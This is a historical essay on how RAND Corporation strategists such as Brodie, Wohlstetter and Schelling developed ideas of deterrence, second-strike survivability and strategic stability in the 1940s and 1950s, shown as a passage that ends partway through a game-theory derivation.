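# Civilian strategists at RAND and the invention of nuclear arms control

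## RAND, the Air Force and nuclear war planning around 1950

Nuclear arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make nuclear war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, whether or not either side gives up weapons. The idea took shape in the United States in the late 1950s, largely among civilian economists, political scientists, mathematicians and physicists who studied nuclear war. Many of them worked at or for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, funded mostly by the US Air Force. Ideas from this circle later appeared in American war plans, weapon designs and treaties with the Soviet Union. Judging how much of this the civilians caused is harder than establishing what they wrote, and requires some knowledge of what sort of institution RAND was and how the United States planned for nuclear war before its strategists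 had much to say about it.

### From Douglas Aircraft to an independent corporation

During the Second World War the British and American forces employed scientists to work out how best to use new weapons, a practice known as operational or operations research. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* recounts a case from 1941. British aircraft were setting their depth charges to explode a hundred feet down, because a U-boat had on average two minutes' warning, enough time to dive that far. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues studied the combat records and saw that pilots could no longer locate a submarine at that depth and could hit only those they had surprised near the surface. Once the aircraft set their charges for 25 feet, the results improved so sharply that captured German crews suspected a new explosive.

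General Henry "Hap" Arnold commanded the Army Air Forces, which became a separate Air Force in 1947. He feared that the people who had left universities and industry to work on the war would go back as soon as it ended. On 1 October 1945 he met the aircraft manufacturer Donald Douglas and several others at an air base near San Francisco and pledged $10 million of leftover research money for a group of civilians to study intercontinental warfare. According to American Heritage, Arnold had already considered where to put the group. A university could not easily handle classified work, civil service pay was too low, and a company would have conflicts of interest. He set aside the concern about conflicts of interest because he trusted Douglas, a hunting and fishing friend whose daughter had married Arnold's son.

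Project RAND, short for "research and development", was running as a separate division of Douglas Aircraft by March 1946 (Hounshell 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*). It delivered its first report, on the design of an artificial satellite, that May. The staff had three weeks to write it because the Air Forces wanted to get ahead of a rival Navy study.

The conflict of interest that Arnold had dismissed resurfaced within two years. Douglas sold aircraft to the Air Force, and one of its divisions was advising the Air Force on which to buy. Hounshell traces the pressure for a separation to Douglas's own managers, who had concluded that RAND's privileged position was making it harder for the company to win aircraft contracts. RAND's researchers were also uncomfortable in a firm that existed to make products. RAND incorporated as an independent nonprofit on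 14 May 1948, and INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* dates the transfer of the Air Force contract to that November. The Ford Foundation supplied an interest-free loan and guaranteed a bank loan. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND* puts the resulting operating capital at $1 million.

The separation made RAND independent of Douglas Aircraft, but the Air Force remained its main source of money until the early 1960s.

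### The contract, the choice of problems and the secrets

RAND's terms with the Air Force were unusually loose. In a talk from around 1955, RAND traced its statement of work to the office of General Curtis LeMay, who briefly ran research and development for the air staff in 1946. The task was to study "the broad subject of air warfare" and recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities". RAND and the Air Force took "preferred" in the economist's sense, meaning the cheapest way to do a given job or the greatest capability for a given budget. In a regulation, the Air Force also told RAND to examine alternative strategies as well as alternative machines, so an analyst who began with the price of a bomber had official grounds to go on to ask how to fight.

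RAND also chose most of its own subjects. Its anniversary volume, *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), calls this perhaps the most important of its founding principles, which also included a broad mandate and ready access to decision-makers. In the mid-1950s a committee of RAND's directors and division chiefs kept the programme under review, and a group of senior Air Force officers met with them twice a year. When the Air Force asked its staff agencies for a list of long-range problems that RAND might study, RAND had already started or scheduled work on most of them. One speaker offered this as proof of a shared understanding, but it could equally mean that RAND had learned to anticipate what its sponsor wanted. RAND's freedom had limits even then. When the Air Force asked for work on logistics, RAND recommended that another organisation do it, but the Air Force insisted and RAND set up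 a logistics programme. More serious attempts at control came in the 1960s.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, at first refused RAND's analysts the special clearances they needed for research on atomic bombs. It granted them in July 1947, after LeMay applied some pressure. RAND formed a three-person physics division early in 1948, and an electronic door later separated the physicists from everyone else.

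The clearances proved valuable in 1951, when Ernst Plesset, who by then headed the division, learned through friends at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that a hydrogen bomb looked feasible. He recruited an economist, a missile engineer and a political scientist to work out its effects. They laid circles of blast and heat damage over maps of cities and battlefields. According to American Heritage, they estimated that 55 bombs of 20 megatons, each a thousand times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. The missile engineer, James Lipp, dropped out after three weeks. By March 1952 Plesset was briefing the secretaries of defence and state.

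### The strategists

Most of the people who became known for thinking about nuclear strategy came from the smaller parts of RAND. According to Hounshell, the Missiles Department took 29 per cent of the research budget in the first half of 1949, while Social Science took 11, Nuclear Physics 9 and Economics 6. The records suggest that RAND's section on "military worth" included some social scientists from the start, and Hounshell found no direct evidence for the familiar story that the mathematician John Williams brought them in.

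Eight names recur in what follows:

- Bernard Brodie, a political scientist and naval theorist from Yale, joined the RAND staff in 1951 and was the political scientist on Plesset's team.
- Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, began as a consultant in 1951, then joined the staff and led its study of bomber bases.
- Herman Kahn, a staff physicist, moved from calculating the effects of bombs to civil defence, and in 1960 published *On Thermonuclear War*.
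- William Kaufmann taught political science at Princeton before joining the staff in 1956.
- Thomas Schelling, an economist at Yale and then Harvard, was a consultant who spent the academic year 1958–59 at RAND.
- Fred Iklé, a Swiss-born sociologist on the staff, studied how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident.
- Henry Rowen, a staff economist, worked with Wohlstetter on the bomber bases and went to the Pentagon in 1961.
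- Alain Enthoven, also an economist, was on the staff from 1956 to 1960 and then left for the Pentagon.

RAND did not distinguish sharply between staff and visitors. In their acknowledgements, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked Schelling in an alphabetical list of "the RAND staff" that also included Brodie, Enthoven and Kaufmann.

### Brodie's argument of 1946

Brodie did his best-known work before RAND hired him. He was a 35-year-old professor working on sea power when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he dropped that subject and started a book about the new weapon. He and his Yale colleagues had finished a restricted draft of *The Absolute Weapon* by February 1946.

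The book is a founding text on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. For example, a government that could destroy New York in a day holds back because it expects to lose its own capital the day after.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror intrinsic to it. In the chapter *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. A defender who shot down nine bombers in ten would still lose his cities, but the aggressor would lose his own too, and no victory would be worth that loss. Having destroyed the enemy's cities some hours or days earlier would be little comfort. Brodie wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact", since retaliation did not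 have to be certain so long as the attacker believed there was a good chance of it.

Brodie concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee the ability to retaliate in kind. The military establishment had so far existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The retaliatory force he sketched would sit on many widely dispersed reservations, with its own communications and with its bombs and aircraft or rockets underground where possible. Its commander would have authority to act once he had established that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the supreme command might by then be dead.

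He recognized limits to his argument. He assumed that each side had plenty of bombs, at a time when only the United States had any. He admitted that fear of retaliation might not restrain "madmen rulers", though it might restrain their generals. He also thought the bomb could deter a direct attack on a great power and still encourage blackmail of weaker countries, much as Hitler had made bloodless gains by exploiting other governments' horror of war. His sketch did not address cost or explain how an air force would keep such a force intact under attack.

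### Disarmament at the United Nations

The obvious alternative in 1946 was disarmament, which means reducing or abolishing weapons, usually with abolition as the end point. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations, proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic work, with powers of inspection and penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb prohibited before the controls began, and would not accept inspection on that scale.

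Before the talks began, Brodie had warned that if every country but one honoured a ban, the cheat would hold a concealed monopoly, which he thought one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. He therefore wanted safeguards "promising practically 100 per cent effectiveness". This standard gets harder to meet as disarmament proceeds, because ten hidden bombs matter little among thousands but might be decisive if everyone else had none. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission reached deadlock in 1948 and suspended its work the next year. A new Disarmament Commission followed in 1952, and a five-power subcommittee met from 1954 to 1957 without producing an agreement.

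### Strategic Air Command and massive retaliation

In 1948 LeMay took command of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that operated the long-range bombers. SAC grew from about 71,000 people before the Korean War to 171,000 by the end of 1953. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved the war plans, but SAC drew up the main one and considered targeting its own responsibility. The regional commands also had nuclear weapons and plans. When SAC's planners compared the plans, they found 121 airfields in Europe that more than one command intended to hit. LeMay's solution was a single national target list.

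The plans leaned towards striking early. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens the exchange, usually to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, such as an American raid on Soviet airfields while the bombers are still parked there. Official policy ruled out preventive war, but LeMay told a conference of Air Force commanders in April 1950 that the country need not wait for an enemy attack to land before starting its own. The RAND analyst Carl Builder, writing in RAND's anniversary volume, describes an unspoken assumption among the planners that they would somehow have enough warning to launch before the Soviet attack arrived. That assumption gave them much less reason to dig shelters at the bases. Brodie had assumed instead that the United States would probably be hit first.

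Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear forces, instead of at cities. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) set out two tasks. The first, destroying the Soviet bloc's air power, was an example of counterforce. The second was the systematic destruction of "war-supporting resources". Since much of a country's industry is in or near its cities, carrying out both tasks would hardly have spared them.

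President Eisenhower's administration made this force the centre of national policy. The Air Force's share of the defence budget rose from about a quarter in 1950 to nearly half by 1955. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the policy publicly on 12 January 1954, largely on financial grounds. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) put the total cost of security at over $50 billion a year and warned that the country could not keep preparing to meet every kind of attack wherever an enemy chose to make it. He compared the alternative to a town where people lock their doors but do not keep an armed guard in every house, because would-be burglars expect the community to catch and punish them. The United States would rely mainly on a capacity "to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing".

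Dulles's phrase "massive retaliatory power" gave the policy its name, massive retaliation. His speech was less absolute than the name, since he said that local defence would always be important and left open what would bring on a nuclear response. That vagueness saved money and kept an enemy guessing, but it relied on the belief that the United States would risk a nuclear war over a small one. The speaker in RAND's talk to the Air Force a year or so later said that as both sides acquired plenty of bombs, the Soviet Union might use the threat of all-out war as cover for limited gains. He added that RAND was "just getting into" the problem.

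### Systems analysis

RAND approached such problems through systems analysis, which compared whole alternatives for a military task by cost and effect, taking the enemy's response into account. Blackett had worked with existing aircraft and combat reports, whereas RAND's analysts were studying unbuilt bombers in a hypothetical war. RAND argued that because such questions involved engineering, logistics, economics and politics, no one could be an expert in the whole, and a team drawn from several fields might do better than any one person's intuition.

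RAND's first large study, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson, sought the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. His team calculated results for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, finishing shortly after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Looking for the most damage per dollar, they recommended a very large fleet of cheap aircraft of Second World War type. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a much more advanced bomber, hated the recommendation. Hounshell calls the study a debacle, and the pilots' preference was only part of the reason. Paxson's team had also assumed that the campaign would consist of a single strike, and they had ignored the shortage of fissile material, so they proposed a vast fleet for a country with very few bombs.

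A study with faultless arithmetic could still give a useless answer if the analysts had chosen the wrong thing to maximise. RAND staff called this the "specification problem" and worked hard on it without finding a general solution. Their next big study, on air defence, had the same problem and ended in 1951. RAND then stopped looking for a complete science of air warfare and turned to narrower questions with large potential benefits. One of these, which the Air Force had brought to RAND in 1951, was where to base SAC's bombers overseas.

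## The bomber base study and the second strike, 1951–1959

The Air Force's question was about construction and supply. SAC's new medium bomber, the B-47 jet, could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling, so it needed airfields abroad. For fiscal year 1952 alone, Congress had voted $3.5 billion for bases at home and overseas. In May 1951 Charles Hitch, head of RAND's economics division, offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, who had come to RAND from a failing manufacturer of prefabricated houses. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), an admiring collection of papers by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, recounts that he at first took the problem for routine logistics but changed his mind over a weekend.

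He worked with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work, and the team delivered a secret summary in March 1953. The full report, R-266, followed in April 1954.

### Bases as targets

Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, began from the Air Force's plan for 1956, as it stood about a year before the report. SAC would have about 1,600 B-47s, counting the reconnaissance version, along with some 300 older B-36s and a wing of new B-52s. In peacetime, about three-quarters of the medium bombers would be on some 30 airfields in the United States, while the rest were abroad on rotation. In war, nearly all of them would fly to a network of about 70 overseas bases. Roughly half of these were operating bases,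 where the bombers would be kept between missions with their crews, spare parts and fuel. The others were only for stops on the way.

The plan made sense on its own terms. A B-47 had a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles (about 3,200 kilometres), and the American bases lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the industrial heartland of the Soviet Union. But the plan dated from a time when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs. Wohlstetter's team asked how it would work in a two-sided war, with Soviet bombers attacking SAC while SAC was trying to carry out its own attack. They compared four arrangements for wartime:

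- operating bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union;
- operating bases overseas but further back, which they called intermediate;
- bases in the United States, with tanker aircraft refuelling the bombers in the air;
- bases in the United States, with the bombers landing overseas to refuel.

All four basing plans kept most of the bombers at home in peacetime and used some tankers. They differed in where the bombers would be based once the fighting started and where they would refuel.

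### The four distances

Choosing a base meant compromising between its distances from four places: the target, a good point of entry into the Soviet air defences, the source of supply in the United States, and the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it.

Distance to the target mattered because extra range was expensive. A B-47 force that relied on tankers cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200, because each additional tanker added less range than the one before. Refuelling on the ground was far cheaper. Building, equipping and supporting a refuelling base added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, not counting the cost of defending the base or of damage it might suffer. The team then estimated the cost of a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet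 industrial targets. The campaign cost 3.2 times as much with refuelling in the air as with refuelling on the ground, although both forces flew the same bombers from the same American bases.

Some bases abroad would also give bombers better points of entry into Soviet airspace. The short routes from the United States crossed the Arctic, and if all the bombers came that way, the Soviet Union could mass its fighters in the north. Bombers that could refuel at several places around the Soviet periphery would force the defenders to spread out. Bombers from the south could also fly more of the way in darkness, when few Soviet fighters would be effective.

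Operating a bomber wing from a main base overseas raised its peacetime cost by more than half, but the length of the supply line to that base made little difference.

The team first studied SAC's bases in the United States. It estimated that, with the defences planned for 1956, a single high-altitude mass strike using 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers there. With adequate warning, the loss fell below 20 per cent because most of the aircraft could take off and escape. Many of the bases were too close to the edge of the radar network to get that warning, but the remedies were fairly cheap: more radar, bases further inland, crews kept close at hand, and an evacuation order that SAC could give without waiting for a national alert.

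The overseas bases had no equivalent remedy. Five-sixths of the planned bases were within a hundred miles of the sea, and warning times were too short for evacuation. A 40-kiloton bomb, about twice as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, could be expected to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft exposed on most bases. A few such bombs would therefore eliminate most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States and flown abroad as planned.

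### Refuelling bases and operating bases

A refuelling base might be on the same site as an operating base, but it would be empty most of the time. A bomber would stay at a base near Soviet territory for only two or three hours. The team proposed having many more such bases than the traffic required and using them irregularly, with feints and dummy aircraft to waste Soviet bombs. Even an attack at the busiest hour would then catch only a small percentage of the force. The fixed equipment was simple enough to duplicate and protect against blast.

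Another advantage of this defence, and probably the study's most durable insight, was that it hardly depended on how strong the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union could respond to twice as many operating bases by aiming twice as many bombs at them, and to aircraft spread out on each field by using bigger bombs, but neither response threatened bombers that were kept away from the bases.

In the final comparison, the cheapest system was to base bombers in the United States and refuel them on the ground overseas, whether the Soviet Union used 30 or 120 bombs of 100 kilotons against SAC. Refuelling American-based bombers in the air cost more than using forward operating bases if the Soviet Union used 30 bombs, and the same if it used 120. Intermediate bases did worst, because the Air Force would have to pay for the longer range and would still lose bombers on the ground.

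The best argument for basing bombers overseas was that they could strike more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen had noted in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (1952) that moving a force overseas could multiply the number of its strikes in a given period by more than two and a half, and that the Air Force cared a good deal about such differences. By 1954 Wohlstetter and colleagues had concluded that a home-based force would destroy its targets faster for the same budget, even if each overseas bomber flew twice as often, because an overseas force spent so much of its money on supplies, defences and bombers that would never leave the ground. Frequent strikes also mattered less with atomic bombs than they had in the Second World War, when bombers had to wear a target down gradually.

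The team also considered whether SAC could destroy the Soviet air force first and then move overseas safely, but thought this unlikely. Soviet bombers could evacuate and disperse just as American ones could, and the Americans knew only some of the Soviet airfields' locations, with their knowledge getting worse. By the time the overseas bases were safe, SAC would have finished most of its other work.

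Wohlstetter preferred to set uncertain assumptions in favour of the option he expected to lose, according to Zarate and Sokolski, and this made such comparisons hard to dismiss. The method does not guard against every error. Overestimating the Soviet bomber force, for example, would bias the comparison against overseas operating bases more than against any other option. The test with only 30 Soviet bombs partly addresses that problem, but the team ran most of its campaigns against Soviet industry and admitted that forward bases did better against targets such as supply lines, where the bombing had to keep up with events on the ground.

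### From bases to the power to strike back

The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) undid part of this work. The plan for the American bases depended on warning, and a missile would arrive with little or none. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in the same year as the base report that the defences planned or recommended for SAC in the 1950s, including their own, would be "entirely ineffective" against ICBMs.

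In September 1956, RAND moved from the question of where bombers should refuel to whether the United States could retaliate at all. Its second report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back* (R-290), rejected the usual practice of judging deterrence by counting each side's bombers before the war. One atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a whole field of modern jets, so what mattered was how many bombers would survive. RAND wanted what came to be called a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive a first strike and still retaliate. Brodie had called for such a force in 1946, and RAND had now tried to work out what it would require.

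A team of engineers, meteorologists, physicists and Air Force officers used maps to plan hypothetical Soviet attacks on the Strategic Air Command (SAC), allowing for winds, navigation errors and breakdowns. In one attack set in 1956, 148 bombers skirted the American radars at low altitude and destroyed 95 per cent of the American aircraft on the bases they attacked. Two-thirds of the bombers were Bulls, a Soviet copy of the wartime B-29, on one-way missions. In another attack, 56 longer-range bombers got through, nearly all singly, and destroyed or damaged 86 per cent of SAC's bombers. For 1961, the team assumed that the Soviets had 250 ICBMs and that SAC could get a third of its force off the ground in fifteen minutes. The missiles still damaged about 70 per cent of the bombers and tankers.

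RAND recommended some fifty measures, at a cost of $3.4 billion over six years, or about 5 per cent of what the country planned to spend on SAC and its defences. They fell into four groups, and RAND argued that none would work without the others:

- Compel the attacker to send a bigger and more visible raid, by sheltering aircraft and dispersing bombs.
- Get more warning, by moving bases away from the coasts, running a radar line across Mexico and installing an automatic alarm that would report a nuclear explosion at any base.
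- Speed up SAC's response, partly by letting bombers take off on uncertain warning and come home unless ordered onward.
- Prepare civil and military airfields across the country where scattered bombers could refuel, regroup and set out again.

Half the money was for concrete shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. RAND calculated that the Soviet Union would need 250 early ICBMs to destroy 80 per cent of the bomber force if the aircraft were unprotected, and 16,800 if they were in shelters. The difference was so large because the missiles were expected to miss by miles.

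RAND then compared two ways of spending the same $3.4 billion. If the Air Force bought 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers, with none of the force on alert, the bombers that survived a joint missile and bomber attack would destroy 8 per cent of their targets, and perhaps less. If it bought the protective measures instead, they would destroy 85 per cent. The targets were Soviet cities. RAND reasoned that the main deterrent had to be the threat to what remained in the Soviet Union, because most of the Soviet strategic force would already have taken off by the time SAC retaliated.

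### The six hurdles

Both reports were classified. The argument reached the public after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and showed that it had rockets powerful enough to reach the United States. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the belief, which he considered nearly universal, that neither side would dare start a general war because both had hydrogen bombs. He attributed this belief to Winston Churchill, Blackett and the diplomat George Kennan, among others. The journal *Foreign Affairs* published a shortened version of the paper in January 1959.

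He replied that owning the bombs proved very little. A force meant to deter an attack has to meet six requirements. It must operate in peacetime for years, at an affordable cost and without too many false alarms and accidents. It must survive the enemy's attack. Its commanders must decide to retaliate and get the order through. Its aircraft or missiles must reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and then destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered, dispersed or evacuated.

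An example with invented figures shows why survival mattered so much to him. Suppose a country owns 100 bombers, which clears the first hurdle, and each later stage has a fixed chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of success | Bombers left, unprotected force | Bombers left, protected force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the first strike | 0.2 or 0.8 | 20 | 80 |
| Receive the order | 0.8 | 16 | 64 |
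| Reach enemy territory | 0.8 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
| Get through the defences | 0.6 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| Destroy the target | 0.7 | 5.4 | 21.5 |

The unprotected force destroys about 5 targets and the protected one about 21. To get the same result without protection, the country would have to buy 400 bombers, and even that would work only if the enemy did not build more missiles. Wohlstetter thought the country would lose such a race. He estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers would cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while the missile that might destroy it would cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

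The multiplication also overstates what the unprotected force could do. It uses the same chance of getting through for each bomber whether 13 or 51 attack, but the defenders could concentrate on 13 more easily than on 51. The enemy also chooses how to attack after seeing where the force is weakest.

No weapon then in prospect easily cleared all six hurdles. Polaris, the submarine missile the Navy was developing, was very likely to survive an attack, but orders might not easily reach the submarine, and the missile was too small to carry many decoys to help it past the defences. Wohlstetter worried more about the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They were close to the Soviet Union, slow to fuel and, as far as he could tell from the newspapers, unsheltered. The United States could use them to strike first, but they would probably not survive a Soviet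 first strike, so they might provoke the attack they were meant to prevent.

The argument was weakest in moving from a vulnerable force to a real danger of war. If Brodie was right that a good chance of retaliation would restrain an aggressor, the prospect of even 5 bombs on 5 cities ought to be enough. RAND had answered in 1956 that this depended on what else the aggressor had to fear. Japanese planners had debated whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60, and they went ahead although most leaned towards the worse figure. Wohlstetter applied this to Moscow. A Soviet government facing defeat in a smaller war, a spreading revolt in its satellites or an American attack might judge a surprise strike the smaller risk, particularly as the country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. Soviet leaders could have reasoned this way,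 but he offered no evidence that they did, and the calculations about bombers could not provide any.

### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force gave up the plan that RAND had criticised. According to Wohlstetter, it decided in the early 1950s to bring many of the bombers back to the United States and to use the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. Because the bombers' range had hardly changed, he was certain that the aim was to make them less vulnerable.

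It is harder to say how much of this was RAND's doing. Wohlstetter and his colleagues wrote in 1954 that the plan was already changing as the Soviet stockpile grew. The Air Force had decided to run some of its medium bombers from American bases and stage them through overseas ones, much as the report recommended. It already intended to use its heavy bombers in roughly that way, and most of the overseas sites RAND wanted were on its list. SAC also had its own plan for evacuating its American bases.

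The dates leave room for RAND's influence despite this apparent evidence against it. The team delivered its summary in March 1953 and briefed it widely in the Air Staff and the commands, and an Air Staff committee had completed an analysis of it by September. The changes the 1954 report mentions date from early that year. The Air Force may therefore have been responding to the Soviet stockpile, to RAND, or to RAND's account of what the stockpile meant. Zarate and Sokolski credit Wohlstetter's studies with having "revolutionized" how the United States based its nuclear forces. The record fits a more modest claim, that the study gave the Air Force a costed alternative when it had begun to doubt its own plan.

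The alternative at the centre of the 1954 report, which relied on overseas refuelling stops, did not last long because those stops also became too exposed. By 1958 Wohlstetter regarded any bomber that had to land overseas on its way to the target as doubtful, and he valued the bases mainly for the journey home.

The second report met more resistance. Some of its measures were under way by the time it appeared, and the Air Force was already planning to expand from 29 to 55 bomber bases in the United States and to keep a third of the force on alert. SAC reached that level of alert in 1960, and a network of bomb alarms was installed around bases and cities soon afterwards. But the Air Force never built the bomber shelters, which made up half the programme's cost. It preferred to get its aircraft off the ground quickly, even though RAND had warned that an alert alone would not protect SAC from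 missiles.

Part of the disagreement was about who would strike first. LeMay, who ran SAC until 1957, did not intend to wait on his airfields for a Soviet attack, so he had little reason to spend $1.7 billion on concrete. Robert Sprague, a businessman serving on a presidential panel on the danger of nuclear attack, later recalled LeMay telling him in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their bombers, he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay answered that it was his policy.

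RAND had addressed this view directly. It argued that an American government would need time and wide consultation to decide to attack, and that the secret might get out in the meantime. SAC would have to be safe while it prepared, and the attack might fail because the Soviet Union could protect its bombers too. Above all, a large unprotected SAC gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack, since an enemy "could win if and only if he struck first". RAND still called the ability to launch a quick first strike against Soviet bases important, but it objected to a force that would be useless in any other kind of war.

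Airmen who already wanted more bombers could also accept the theory and treat the second strike as a new reason to buy them. In February 1959 *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, endorsed Wohlstetter's basic thesis. It argued that since the country could count only on what it would have left after an attack, its deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". RAND had been careful to say that its study did not settle how many bombers the country needed. Overseas bases had their defenders as well. Replying to a General Smith in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter called such bases "indispensable" and said he had discussed only one of their uses.

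### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies and politicians expected the Soviet Union to build ICBMs much faster than the United States. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, but it did not exist. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had reduced their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was about four.

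RAND had overestimated Soviet strength. It tested its proposals against a projected 1960–61 Soviet force of 500 ICBMs and 500 heavy bombers, then checked whether the results held against a weaker force of 250 ICBMs and 300 bombers. In 1961 the Soviet Union had no more than about 200 heavy bombers, and it did not reach 250 ICBMs until the mid-1960s, so even the weaker force was far stronger than the real one. RAND had described its estimates as reasonable to low and had pointed out that earlier intelligence estimates had been too low.

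Wohlstetter argued in his defence that deterrence has to hold against what an enemy could do, whatever he intends. RAND had said in 1956 that it did not think an attack was imminent, and that this was a question of "Soviet intention rather than Soviet capability". In 1958 Wohlstetter added that American ignorance of the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles would not hold the Soviet Union back, because its planners would know both. Bases, shelters and radar lines also took years to build, and RAND expected no substantial improvement until three years after a decision.

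This is a good answer to anyone who thought the Soviet leaders too cautious to attack, but a weaker one to the missile gap, where the estimate of Soviet capability was itself wrong. The part of the argument that did not depend on the numbers holds up best. Wohlstetter had complained all along that Americans were treating deterrence as a contest to match Soviet rockets, and bombers on open airfields were still vulnerable after the United States turned out to be ahead. The hypothetical attacks of 1956 relied largely on old propeller-driven bombers and did not depend on the missile estimates either.

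Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote in the 1954 base study that operating bases overseas might deserve a second look if Soviet atomic forces turned out to be much smaller than expected and this "was known with confidence". Nobody in Washington had that confidence about the Soviet missile force until 1961.

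## Schelling's theory of stability, 1958–1960

Wohlstetter and his colleagues worried that the Soviet government might decide to attack. Early in 1958 Thomas Schelling, on sabbatical in London from Yale, began to study the danger of a war that neither government wanted. SAC had begun to keep bombers ready to take off within minutes of an alarm, and some alarms would be false.

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire to avoid being shot.

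RAND printed the paper that April in a series it used mostly for work that authors did in their own time. Wilson (2019) drew on an interview and letters from Schelling for the history *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, but could not establish why Schelling had chosen the subject. Schelling told Wilson only that it "seemed a problem to understand".

### When fear makes an attack look sensible

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a government rates its losses at 0 if there is peace, 60 if there is a war in which it strikes first, and 100 if there is a war in which the enemy strikes first. Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if the government waits. Striking first brings a certain loss of 60, while waiting brings an average loss of 100 × p. Striking first therefore looks better once p exceeds 60 per cent.

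Neither government wants this war, since neither loses anything by staying at peace. But p, the probability that the other government attacks, depends on what that government believes. If each thinks the other is likely enough to attack, both have a reason to strike, and both turn out to be right.

If the government protects its forces so that being struck means a loss of 70 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 60/70, or about 86 per cent. The enemy is just as hostile, but the government has less to lose by waiting and can do so despite more alarming evidence. Protecting the enemy's forces helps too, because a first strike would then destroy fewer weapons and bring heavier retaliation. If striking first means a loss of 75 instead of 60, the threshold rises from 60 to 75 per cent, even with the government's own forces still exposed.

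The example assumes that a government loses nothing if peace continues. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls the theory's neglect of what governments expect from continued peace "a significant omission". If a government expects a loss of 30 from peace, perhaps because it is losing a smaller war, the original threshold falls from 60 to about 43 per cent. Wohlstetter imagined Soviet leaders in this kind of position, choosing a surprise attack as the smaller risk.

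### The payoff table

Schelling first tried to model the burglar's predicament with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. His table lists side 1's payoff first and side 2's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Side 2 waits | Side 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Side 1 attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both, so two sides that understood each other would wait. Schelling then added a chance that a side attacks when it should not, through irrationality, through a mistake, or because the table misstates what it really wants. Call this chance P₁ for side 1 and P₂ for side 2, and assume that both sides know both figures. Let h be the gain from attacking alone, here 0.5, and −h the victim's loss. Side 1 then compares two values:

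- Attacking is worth h × (1 − P₂), because it pays only if side 2 was going to wait.
- Waiting is worth (1 − P₂) − h × P₂, because it brings 1 if side 2 waits and −h if side 2 attacks.

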